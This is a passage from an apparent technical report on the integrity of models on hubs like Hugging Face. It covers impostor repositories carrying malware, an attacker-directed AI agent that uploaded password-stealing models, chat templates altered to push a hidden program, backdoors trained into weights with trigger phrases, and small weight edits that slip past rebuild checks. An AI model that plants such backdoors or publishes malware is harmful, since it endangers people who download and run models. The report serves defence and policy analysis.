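A download tool that had saved the number 1041 would stop on 2 June. Someone who first used the model in July would have no saved number, but could learn from the log that the name had an earlier owner. Cloud services could also follow the log. Google's daily scan looks for models whose owner has gone, so it might miss a name that an attacker registered between two scans.

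A publisher's own signature gives better protection here, because whoever takes over the name `DentalAI` still can't log in to the company's identity provider. But a company that closes may also let its web domain lapse. The domain's next owner could receive email at the old addresses and might be able to get a certificate for one of them.

Saraf and Balassiano advise users to pin models to a commit hash, which would block the attacker's version, and to keep private copies of important models. They also recommend searching code for model names in unexpected places such as comments and default settings.

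The simplest remedy would be for the hub never to let anyone reuse a deleted account's name. This would make some useful names permanently unavailable, so the hub might apply the rule only to accounts whose models people had downloaded.

### The false privacy filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the genuine address as `openai/privacy-filter`. In early May, a fake repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list.

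HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the impostor copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The impostor added an instruction to run a script that stole passwords and other data from Windows computers. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

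The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, and HiddenLayer concludes that the figures were almost certainly inflated. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the number of victims, and users could not rely on them as a sign of safety.

If Hugging Face had signed uploads by default, this repository would have had a valid signature from `Open-OSS`. An automatic check that the signer matched the account on the page would also have passed, and it would have run only after the user had chosen the wrong page. Signing would have protected only users who already required the signer to be OpenAI.

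One function in the malicious script had a name suggesting it verified a checksum, which is another reason not to rely on checking tools that come with the model.

A log would have helped investigators somewhat. HiddenLayer found six more repositories, under another account, with a nearly identical script. All six contained the same file, so searching the log for its hash would have found them, but not the OpenAI look-alike, which used a slightly different version. HiddenLayer could connect the two versions because both fetched their instructions from the same outside web page. The attacker could therefore also change what the script did without changing any file on the hub, and the log would not have recorded the change.

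Verifying organisations addresses the user's mistake more directly. A hub can ask a company to prove that it controls its web domain and then mark the company's page as verified. This connects the account `openai` with the company OpenAI, which a signature in the account's name can't do alone. The connection matters because impostors may register a known organisation's exact name, as Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warns. If the real company has never joined the hub, the impostor's signature will show the company's name.

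A missing mark is only a weak warning, since most honest publishers won't have one. Users could also have taken `Open-OSS` for a volunteer project that shared copies of open models. The hub could instead compare each new description with those of verified organisations, and tell visitors about any near match with a link to the original. It probably shouldn't block such pages automatically, because people who adapt or convert a model often copy its description for good reasons.

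Warnings about new accounts would miss attackers who plan ahead. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the security company JFrog found 175 Hugging Face accounts with 3,501 pages that led visitors to malware. Most of the accounts dated from the previous year, but the attackers created all the pages on one day. A program monitoring a public log could have detected 175 accounts that each published about 20 pages within hours.

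### Models published by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported that an AI agent was publishing malicious models on Hugging Face. The agent ran on ARTEX, an open-source system that uses language models to automate break-ins. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's finding that an AI agent uploaded a program for stealing passwords and access keys, disguised as a small Llama model. Fourteen seconds later, the program ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test, and published the agent's keys. About five hours after that, the same account uploaded a second malicious model under a new account name.

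The same day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories, nine of which were only tests. JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from anyone else. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

Default signing would have covered all 13 repositories, much as PyPI and npm have published malicious packages with valid attestations. The signatures would have been accurate, since the account did upload the files. But the account was new and its owner could abandon it without losing anything, so users could learn almost nothing from its name.

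The account kept the same ID when its name changed, so Hugging Face already has an identifier that it could put in signatures. Anyone who saw that ID on both models could have connected the second to the first.

### What scanners look for

Scanners and safer file formats, unlike signatures, are meant to protect the user's computer from models that are harmful to open. A dangerous model can still pass any one of these three checks.

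| Check | What a pass means | A dangerous model that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | This signer signed exactly these files | A look-alike signed by its own account |
| Malware scan | The scanner recognised nothing harmful | A model that uses a trick the scanner doesn't know |
| Weights in the safetensors format | Opening the weights file runs no code | A folder that also contains a malicious script |

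Hugging Face runs antivirus software on every upload, checks pickle files for suspicious contents and uses scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). Kaggle does not publicly document any such scanning of uploaded models.

These scans miss some malicious uploads. Hugging Face showed no warning for the AI agent's second model, which contained no weights, so a scanner for pickle files had nothing to examine. The harmful part was ordinary code included with the model, which ran if the user allowed it.

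Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, searched all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with a total of 2,428 downloads. Two came from an account that had first uploaded models containing a hidden, inactive program. On 26 November the account changed the models' chat templates so that their replies would encourage users to start the program. All five repositories were still online the next day, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

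Düzgün's title overstates the harm, because not every download leads to an infection and copies of those two models from before 26 November lacked the trigger. But there may be more than five such models, since the search could find only the tricks it was designed to look for. A public log would have helped by recording the 26 November change, so that users could compare hashes to find out which version they had.

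By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Ollama, another service for distributing models, still offered one of the files. Its SHA-256 hash matched that of the file on Hugging Face, so Cornelißen could identify it without downloading the model. If hubs shared the hashes of models they had removed, they could find such copies automatically, though an attacker could avoid detection by changing one byte.

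Safer ways of loading a model can fail too. Digregorio and colleagues studied formats and settings that developers advertise as secure, and found six previously unknown flaws that let a model run an attacker's code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a widely used machine-learning library. The researchers also surveyed practitioners and found that such labels made them feel safer than the protection justified. The results apply mainly to formats that can rebuild an entire model. Safetensors stores only the weights, so there are fewer ways for this kind of flaw to arise.

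### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A publisher can also train harmful behaviour into a model, and the model would still pass all three checks. For example, a publisher could train a coding assistant to leave a security hole whenever a request contains a secret phrase. The weights are still numbers, so a malware scanner finds no program in them and safetensors stores them normally. The publisher signs the finished model, and everyone receives files with the same hash.

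Testers would have to find the phrase that triggers the backdoor. If it consists of four words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁴ (10¹⁶) possibilities. At 1,000 requests per second, trying them all would take about 317,000 years. Testers can do better by guessing what an attacker would choose or by studying the weights, but a clean result doesn't prove the model has no backdoor.

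If someone discovers a backdoor in a model, the model's hash will identify exact copies but not versions that other people have trained further, which have different weights and may still contain the backdoor. Investigators could find these versions more easily if each publisher's signed statement named the model they had started from.

### Identity checks and independent contributors

Hubs could make impersonation harder by letting only verified members publish. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, fears that repeated attacks will force open platforms to restrict access just as open source has won so much public support. According to Clubic's report on her TechCrunch podcast interview, such restrictions would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part. Hugging Face has expanded its monitoring instead, though Solaiman acknowledges that not every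 platform has the resources to do so.

Zach Steindler, who works on supply-chain security at GitHub, told TechCrunch that security can improve without restricting contributors. On npm, for example, GitHub has cancelled old tokens and limited how long new ones last, and the registry is still open.

Signing doesn't require a real name. A student who publishes as `nightowl` can sign with a hub account or a private key, without showing anyone an identity document. Returning users can then check that the student's second model came from the same account or key as the first, which is what they most need to know. Solaiman's concern therefore counts strongly against compulsory identity checks but only weakly against signing by default.

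A pseudonym takes time to become useful. On the first day, `nightowl` looks the same as an attacker's new account, and a cautious company may accept models only from verified organisations. The student could still publish but would lose some users. A hub can limit this effect by not treating the lack of verification as a fault, and by checking identity only when an account claims to be a known company. Such a check would have affected `Open-OSS` only if the hub had treated the copied description as that kind of claim, and it would not have stopped the AI agent.

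Permanent account numbers have a drawback for people who use pseudonyms. Someone who changes their account name to escape harassment would still have the same number, and a public log would connect the old name with the new one. They could open a new account instead, but they would lose the record that made users trust them.

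## Quantised copies and files outside the signature

Someone who finds the right publisher may still run a file that the publisher never signed. People who run models on their own computers typically use a quantised, or lower-precision, copy made by a third party, and the original laboratory's signature doesn't match that copy. A publisher's signature also doesn't cover the files distributed with the weights if the publisher signed only the weights, or new models that other people build from the signed one.

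### How quantisation works

A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it takes up 3.5 gigabytes plus a small overhead, and fits in the memory of many laptops. Many quantised copies use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a free program for running language models.

To make a typical GGUF copy, llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a scale for each block. It then replaces each weight with a small whole number, called a code, so that the code times the scale is close to the original weight. With a scale of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.0683 becomes code 7, which the program reads back as 0.07.

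The scale affects the error in the whole block, so llama.cpp searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. The person making the copy can also supply an importance matrix, a file of statistics from running the model on sample text. Errors in the weights that are important according to these statistics then count more in the search.

### Why the converter's signature isn't enough

The person who converts the model could sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai object that the signature would show only who made the copy, not that it was converted faithfully from the original.

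A converter's signature can't show that a quantised copy is faithful to the original model, but signing copies is still useful. The signature would reveal whether somebody had replaced the file in the hub's storage, and it would let regular users of one converter's work tell it from an impostor's.

To do that, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Linux distributors already check software this way. In Debian's continuous tests, over 96% of the packages in one release are byte-for-byte identical when built twice under different conditions.

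### What 198 repositories recorded

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see how many gave an outsider enough information to repeat the conversion exactly. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For each, they read the model's page and one file's header, looking for the original weights, the importance matrix, the version of the conversion software and that software's build environment.

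None of the 198 had all four. The original weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 (74.7%), counting the original publisher's repository as a source. If the GGUF repository itself must include a full-precision file, the number falls to 111. Only 19 pages listed the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use standard templates. No page or header fully described the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type.

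The zero is partly due to the file format, because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai still reproduced at least three of the 198 files by trying likely environments until one matched. The survey therefore measures what publishers write down rather than whether the files can be reproduced, and a change to the format could improve the result quickly.

### Rebuilding eight files

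Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories in the sample, a 4-bit file (type Q4_K_M) and an 8-bit file (type Q8_0) from each. All four repositories held versions of Qwen, a family of language models, and came from one converter, bartowski, who discloses more than most. They tried the rebuilds on x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use, and on arm64 processors, which recent Macs use.

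| Information used | Exact matches on x86 | Exact matches on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's page, with the published weights and importance matrix | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe for each tensor | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus a compiler setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

A tensor is one of the tables of weights that make up a model. In three of the repositories, the converter had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard recipe implied by the label "Q4_K_M". Their pages didn't mention this, but a rebuilder can read the recipe from the finished file's header. For one small model with 23 published versions, none of the rebuilt files matched without the recipe, and all 23 matched with it on x86.

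The compiler setting controls how the processor rounds. To calculate a × b + c, some programs round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others do both operations together and round once. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. When two possible scales for a block are almost equally good, a difference like this can change which one llama.cpp chooses, and therefore the codes.

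On one machine, the same program produced the same file every time. In a separate experiment, Liu and Tsai tested four formats across the two processor types and found that three differed with default settings. All four matched when the compiler option `-ffp-contract=off` forced separate rounding.

This setting barely affects quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or about 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The measurement covers only one model in one format. A developer had already proposed making the setting standard in llama.cpp, and the proposal was still open in September 2026.

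One of the three files that didn't match on arm64 came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts to the processor of the machine that builds it. The researchers couldn't find the original environment, and this file didn't match on x86 either. The other two differed only in blocks containing only zeros, where the processors stored different codes for the same value.

The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same model and sample text, and none of its 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Converters therefore need to publish the matrix itself, not just a description of how they made it.

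### When a rebuild almost matches

If honest rebuilds can differ slightly, a checker might accept small differences and reject large ones. Liu and Tsai tested this idea on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Honest differences in rounding affected 0.22% of the weights, typically by about 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. Tampering with a weight by moving its code one step typically changed it by about 27%.

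The gap was so large that random tampering was easy to detect once it affected enough weights. A checker who knew which two environments to compare could detect changes to 0.02% of the weights. Allowing for several environments raised that threshold to about 0.2%, so roughly 2 million changes could go unnoticed.

A targeted attack required far less change to the model. Tiny changes to the stored values for a single word, all below the detection threshold, made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts the researchers tried, so this kind of statistical check cannot serve as a guarantee.

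Checking a random sample of blocks exactly is another possible shortcut. If a file has *N* blocks, an attacker has altered *m* of them and the checker rebuilds *k*, the probability of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* blocks from *a*. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker altered 100 of them, the checker would have to rebuild about 810,000 for a 95% chance of catching it. If the attacker altered only one, the checker would have to rebuild 95% of the file. Sampling therefore works worst against the small, careful change that an attacker would prefer, and Liu and Tsai recommend rebuilding the whole file.

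### What a signed conversion record would list

Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a record of everything that went into the copy. The table, which uses invented hashes, follows their list and adds the hash of the finished file.

| Entry | Example | Why a rebuilder needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 6a1f... | To start from the same model |
| Recipe | The precision of each of 335 tensors | A label such as Q4_K_M can leave this open |
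| Importance matrix | The file itself, with hash d904... | A recalculated one may differ |
| Build environment | llama.cpp release b9222, x86, separate rounding | The same inputs can otherwise give different weights |
| Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | 58be... | The finished file contains them too |
| Finished copy | 21c7... | To compare with the rebuilt file |

The last row needs some care because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's location on the converter's computer into the finished file, so two untampered copies can have identical weights but different file hashes. Liu and Tsai avoided this by comparing each tensor separately. A conversion record could list a hash for each tensor, or llama.cpp could leave the location out.

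The "original weights" are often a 16-bit GGUF file that the converter made from the laboratory's release, so a full record would also cover that earlier conversion. Liu and Tsai checked this conversion for one model and reproduced the 16-bit file exactly.

Most users would rely on independent rebuilders rather than rebuild copies themselves. The rebuilders would publish signed results in a transparency log, and users' software would check the log for reported matches or mismatches. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a bad copy. A hub could rebuild copies of its most popular models, since it often stores both the original and the quantised copy, and llama.cpp does the conversion on ordinary processors. The tool ggufpacker already publishes attestations for copies that people can reproduce on different machines.

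A matching rebuild shows that the converter followed the record, but not that the inputs were good. The converter chooses the importance matrix and could choose a harmful one. An attacker can also train a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantisation, as in the published attack Mind the Gap. A rebuild would still match, because the conversion was done correctly. This is a form of hidden behaviour, which signatures on ordinary weights can't reveal either.

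The results also apply only to llama.cpp's method, which runs on the CPU. Other popular methods use graphics processors and may not give repeatable results. Users of copies made with these methods might need secure hardware to confirm which program produced them.

### Signed weights with an unsigned wrapper

A GGUF file contains the weights, tokenizer and chat template, so one signature covers all three. Other releases often keep them in separate files, and a publisher can leave some of the files unsigned, for example by telling the OpenSSF library to ignore them. The application that runs the model adds more files, including settings and the wrapper code that prepares the user's question and formats the answer.

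*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) describes an attack on these surrounding files. The attacker takes a genuine model, changes the wrapper and a settings file, and re-uploads the package. Together, the two changed files alter the answer after the model has produced it, but inspecting either one alone would not reveal the whole attack. The weights still match the original publisher's signature.

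The researchers tried this with 15 models, using a harmless banner as the change. Without defences, the banner appeared in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. With signatures that covered the model but not the wrapper or settings, it still appeared in 73% to 82%. The drop is puzzling because a signature on the weights shouldn't affect the wrapper. It is safer to conclude only that partial signing did not stop the attack.

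The researchers infer from the design that signing the whole package would stop the attack, but they did not test this. The attacker could also sign the whole altered package, so users would still need to check that the signature is the original publisher's.

The attack also needs a secret value in the settings of the machine that runs the model, so the attacker must have some influence over how the victim installs the model. That makes this version less practical than it first appears. Simpler attacks don't have this requirement. In November 2026, for example, an account changed chat templates on Hugging Face to promote a hidden program.

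The paper's defence checks the wrapper's hash each time the application uses the model and records which wrapper handled each answer. This added less than 0.5% to response time. It would catch an edit made after installation, which a single check at download would miss. It needs a trustworthy hash to compare with, which a signed manifest could supply if it included the wrapper.

### Fine-tunes, adapters and merges

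A quantised copy is meant to behave like its original, but people also use published models to make new ones. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, which changes its weights. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that users load alongside an unchanged model. A merge combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them.

An adapter is the easiest of these to trace. Users can check the adapter and the original model against each publisher's signature, as long as the adapter's signed statement names the exact revision it was made for. A merge is arithmetic on existing files, so anyone with a complete record of the steps should be able to repeat it, though rounding might cause the same trouble as in quantisation. Repeating a fine-tune requires the training data and often a lot of computing, and even then the weights may not match exactly. Users of most fine-tuned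 models will therefore have to rely on the publisher's word about where the model came from, or on evidence from the machines that trained it.

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent on the model's page. Liu and Tsai used these declarations to look for original weights. The name helps readers find the parent, but it doesn't identify a revision, and the owner may since have changed or deleted the parent. A hash of the parent in a signed statement would identify it even then.

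### Bills of materials for models

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. For a model, it can include the datasets, licence, parent model and known limitations. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined how complete such lists would be for models on Hugging Face. They started with 2,942,466 public models, kept 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and generated a bill for each with a free tool from OWASP, a software-security organisation.

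The tool scores each bill out of 100. The average was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

| Information in the bill | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Almost every bill had something in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 had more than placeholder text there. The overall score is also generous, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields that every bill contained, such as the format's name and a serial number.

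Erfan and colleagues found many GGUF copies among the 269 top-scoring models. However, Liu and Tsai found no popular GGUF repository that recorded enough information to rebuild the file exactly. A bill of materials can therefore score well without containing the information needed to check the file.

The tool assembled each bill from the model's page, so a gap may mean that the publisher left something out or that the tool failed to find it. Several fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty for all 97,940 models. Some publishers surely describe their model's intended use, so the tool probably missed at least some of these descriptions. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's methods may affect the results.

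The study is also little help on lineage. It collected information about parent models from Hugging Face, but its results don't show how many bills named a parent. Even a complete, signed bill would only record what its signer claimed.

### Records that point back to earlier records

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that creates the evidence during the work. It runs each step, such as preparing data or fine-tuning, inside a protected part of the processor that can prove which software is running. At the end of the step, the system signs a record with the hashes of all inputs and outputs, then adds the record to a public log based on Sigstore's Rekor.

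Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a user can trace a model back through earlier steps. Applied to an invented family of models, the method would produce records like these:

| Record | Step | Earlier records it includes |
|---|---|---|
| A | A laboratory trains a general model | None |
| B | A university fine-tunes it on medical texts | A |
| C | A company fine-tunes it on legal texts | A |
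| D | A volunteer merges the medical and legal models | B and C |
| E | A converter quantises the merged model | D |

If someone later altered record A, its hash would no longer match the one in records B and C. If the company had published no record for its legal model, the volunteer could still list that model's hash, but users could not trace the legal model any further back. They could then decide whether to accept a model with part of its history missing.

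Spoczynski and colleagues tried a prototype on two fine-tuning jobs, one with the language model BERT and one with a model that ranks search results. The prototype added less than 8% to the training time, though they call their performance tests preliminary. They left merges and other combinations of models to future work, so rows D and E go beyond what they demonstrated.

The prototype relies on security features in Intel's CPUs, but laboratories train large models mainly on graphics processors, often thousands at once. The paper describes a current difficulty in supporting proof of what ran on graphics processors, and it leaves training across many machines to future work. Atlas is therefore closer to practical use for a small fine-tune on one server than for a large laboratory's original training run.

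A publisher could also fine-tune a stolen or backdoored model on an ordinary computer outside the system, then bring in the result as a new starting point with no parents. Every later record would be accurate. A user can refuse models whose history begins without evidence of training, but today that would rule out nearly every model on a hub.

Records of this kind would be most useful after someone found a backdoor. If the backdoor were in the laboratory's general model, a hub could follow the records forward from A and warn the users of the four models that came from it. The hub would miss any model whose publisher had hidden its origin. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest adding fingerprinting, which is meant to recognise a model's descendants even after their hashes have changed, but their prototype doesn't include it.

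## Law, official guidance and the right to erasure

In the European Union, a model hub can decide for itself whether to sign uploads or keep a public log of changes. The three EU laws closest to a hub's work, the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Digital Services Act, require neither. A hub that does keep a permanent log has to deal with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people ask an organisation to delete their personal data.

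### Where the duties fall

The three laws place most of their integrity and documentation duties on publishers and on companies that build products with a model.

| Law | A hub that only hosts | The publisher | A company that uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | No separate set of duties for hosting | Must document a general-purpose model, with exemptions for many open ones | Must protect a high-risk system it builds against tampering, under rules that had not begun to apply by December 2026 |
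| Cyber Resilience Act | Generally none for the models it hosts | Must meet security requirements if it makes money from the software | Must check outside components that it builds into its own product |
| Digital Services Act | Must accept reports of illegal content and give reasons for removals | Can challenge a removal | None for using the model |

The documentation that the AI Act requires describes a model, but publishers don't have to include hashes of the model's files. If somebody replaced the weights on a hub, the documentation would still look correct.

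The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. Most apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had reporting duties since 11 September 2026, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A manufacturer that learns of a severe incident, or of a flaw that attackers are already using, must send an early warning within 24 hours, as TechInformed explains.

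In March 2023, GitHub's *Partnering with EU policymakers to ensure the Cyber Resilience Act works* (2023) warned that the proposed law might treat code platforms and package registries as distributors, which have duties of their own. GitHub runs such a platform, so it had an interest in the outcome. Draft wording in GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* (2023) would have excluded most of these platforms. The final text has a narrower exclusion, under which hosting alone doesn't count as putting a product on the market, but a platform becomes a distributor if it supplies software as part of a commercial activity. A hub that offers a volunteer's model as a free download is probably exempt, but one that sold the model might not be.

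This wording is in a recital, one of the non-binding explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. The European Commission's guidance of July 2026 is not binding either.

The Act also creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. Hosting can count as support, but a steward must also play a main role in keeping the particular product viable, which is hard to say of a hub with three million models. Even a steward's duties do not include signing. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to document a security policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities.

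It is also unclear how well the Act's terms fit models. The Act defines free and open-source software by its openly shared source code, and many "open" models include weights but not the training code or data. The terms fit an application built around a model much more clearly.

The reporting duties began two months after the July break-in at Hugging Face. A similar break-in now might still not require a report about the hosted models, because the duties apply to manufacturers. A hub could have to report a break-in that affects its own software, if it sells that software.

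A company that builds a model into its product must exercise "due diligence" over it, even if the model was free. The recital on this duty lists four kinds of check: whether the component carries the EU's conformity mark, whether it gets regular security updates, whether it has known vulnerabilities, and any further security tests. The list doesn't include checking a signature. The first three checks concern the component in general, so a company could complete all three and still run an altered copy.

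### What the guidance recommends

The official advice closest to a change log is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends a signed, append-only record of changes to AI data, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and staff should abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check. The advice is for organisations that use AI and doesn't include making the record public.

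The agencies' guidance describes a risk for hubs that host datasets. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and when a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change the content. An attacker could buy enough domains to tamper with the image dataset COYO-700M for as little as $60. The agencies recommend publishing a hash of each item and discarding any download that doesn't match.

Agencies from eight countries issued *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026) in March. They recommend checking models with hashes or signatures and keeping a register of the versions that staff have tested and approved. They also warn that these checks only compare a file with what its source published, so they miss tampering that happened before publication. In one case study, security checks failed to flag malicious uploads to model-sharing platforms. The guidance explains how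 companies can protect themselves when they use a hub, but it gives no instructions to the hubs.

NIST, the US standards agency, similarly recommends in its 2024 guidance on developing generative AI securely that model producers supply hashes or signatures and that organisations verify the models they acquire. This guidance is also voluntary.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that model hubs check signatures between upload and download, and suggests that they could reject a model whose signature is invalid or whose folder contains files missing from the manifest. It advises publishers to sign as early as possible, and at the latest when they store the model in a hub. The coalition acknowledges that the hub's check adds little for users, who should check signatures themselves, but says it helps the hub detect problems in its own systems.

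This paper, published in November 2025, is not a formal standard. Its claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" is unreliable. A signature can help a publisher show that a harmful copy isn't the one it released, but if the original was faulty, the signature also helps show that the publisher released it. The EU's new product liability rules also make manufacturers liable for unsafe products even if they weren't at fault.

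The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on supply-chain transparency called SCITT. In its design, a publisher sends a signed statement to a separate log service, which returns a receipt proving that the statement is in the log. The design is for supply chains in general, but a model hub could run such a service or require a receipt from one.

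Two other IETF documents concern AI directly, and both are much less advanced than their format suggests. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed evidence from the training data to each answer a model gives. Liu and Tsai note that it is an individual draft, which means no working group has adopted it. The proposed scheme records hashes of the original weights, the quantised copy and the conversion tool. But it doesn't require a record of the importance matrix, so someone rebuilding the quantised copy might still be unable to reproduce it. It also allows a margin of error for each layer, which leaves room for a small, targeted edit.

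The other draft, *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), was written at Huawei and would let an AI agent's host prove that the agent's model parameters are intact. IETF drafts lapse after about six months unless renewed. This version expired in August 2026, and the first version of Sharif's draft expired in October. The OpenSSF format, which companies already use, is a more practical choice for a hub that wants to act now.

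### Erasing a name from the log

Suppose a researcher signs a model with her personal email address and two years later asks the hub to delete her data. The hub can delete her account and the model, but her address is also in a public log designed so that nobody can remove an entry.

Under the GDPR, a person can invoke the right to erasure if, for example, the hub no longer needs their data or relied on consent that they have withdrawn. The hub can refuse if it must keep the data by law or needs it for a legal claim. It might also argue that users' security outweighs the person's objection. That argument is stronger for a model that thousands of people still run than for one that nobody has downloaded.

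Regulators have considered append-only records mainly when writing about blockchains, which raise the same problem. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that technical impossibility doesn't excuse a failure to comply with the GDPR. It advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles, and warned that an operator who hadn't planned for deletion might have to delete the whole chain. The French regulator, CNIL, was somewhat more accommodating in 2018. It accepted that destroying the secret key behind a keyed hash could come close to erasure, but didn't say the two were equivalent.

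Hubs therefore have to plan for deletion before they log the first entry. A Merkle tree allows some deletion. In the eight-entry tree from Go's log, the operator could delete the text of entry 3 and keep only its hash, h3. The root wouldn't change, and inclusion proofs for the other seven entries would still work.

But someone could still use h3 to identify Lena. If they know the rest of the entry, they can try one email address after another until the hash matches. A graphics card that calculates ten billion hashes per second would try a list of a billion addresses in a tenth of a second.

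Adding a long random number, *r*, prevents this. The hub joins *r* to the signer's identity and logs the hash of the two:

*c* = H(*r* ‖ identity)

The process would go as follows.

1. When Lena uploads her model, the hub chooses *r*, calculates *c* and puts *c* in the log.
2. It stores *r* and her address in an ordinary database and sends both to anyone who downloads the model. Their software recalculates *c* and compares it with the log.
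3. When she asks for erasure, the hub deletes *r* and her address. Without *r*, nobody can test a guess.
4. The hub adds a new entry recording that it removed the identity behind the earlier one, and when.

Without the last step, a dishonest hub could use privacy as an excuse to hide an embarrassing entry. Outsiders can count the removals and ask questions if there are suddenly thousands.

The remedy is only partial. Anyone who saved *r* and Lena's address can still connect her with the entry, and new users can no longer check who uploaded the model. She also couldn't search the log for misuse of her name, because *c* is different every time. The remedy wouldn't work with Sigstore's public log, which stores the certificate containing her address. The hub would need its own log, or an identity that reveals less.

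A permanent account number is simpler, and Lena could watch the log for entries under hers. However, the number links all her models, and one of them may include her name. Under the GDPR, the number is still personal data for a hub that can look up its owner. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that such data isn't necessarily personal for someone who has no reasonable way of identifying the person. This ruling may help outside monitors that copy the log. Witnesses face less risk because they keep only checkpoints.

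Someone who released a backdoored model could also ask for erasure. The file's hash and upload time would remain, so investigators could still recognise copies. The hub could keep a private record of the person's identity if it needed one for a legal claim.

### Removing an unlawful model

Removing a model from a hub is easier than removing a name from a public log, because the log doesn't store the model's files. For example, a user might upload an adapter for making sexual images of a real woman and put her full name in the repository's title. Under the Digital Services Act, a hub that learns of illegal content must act quickly to keep its protection from liability. The hub can delete the adapter's files immediately.

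The log entry is harder to deal with if it contains the repository's title. The woman never used the hub, yet her name would stay in the log beside a description of what somebody did to her. Repository names therefore need the same protection as signers' names. The hub could log a number for each repository and keep the readable name outside the log, where it can be deleted.

The remaining hash is useful for finding copies on other hubs, and a regulator who orders a company to delete a model can use it to check whether any are left. It could also help someone looking for the adapter confirm that they had found it, but only if they already had a copy.

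The hub should log the removal too, with a broad reason such as "court order" or "malware". EU law already requires online platforms, except small ones, to send their reasons for removing content, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. A hub could include the reference from that database in its own log.

The NSA and its partners advise using an append-only database only "where feasible", because organisations may need to delete old material. Their concern is material that is no longer relevant rather than privacy.

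### A legal duty or a condition of purchase

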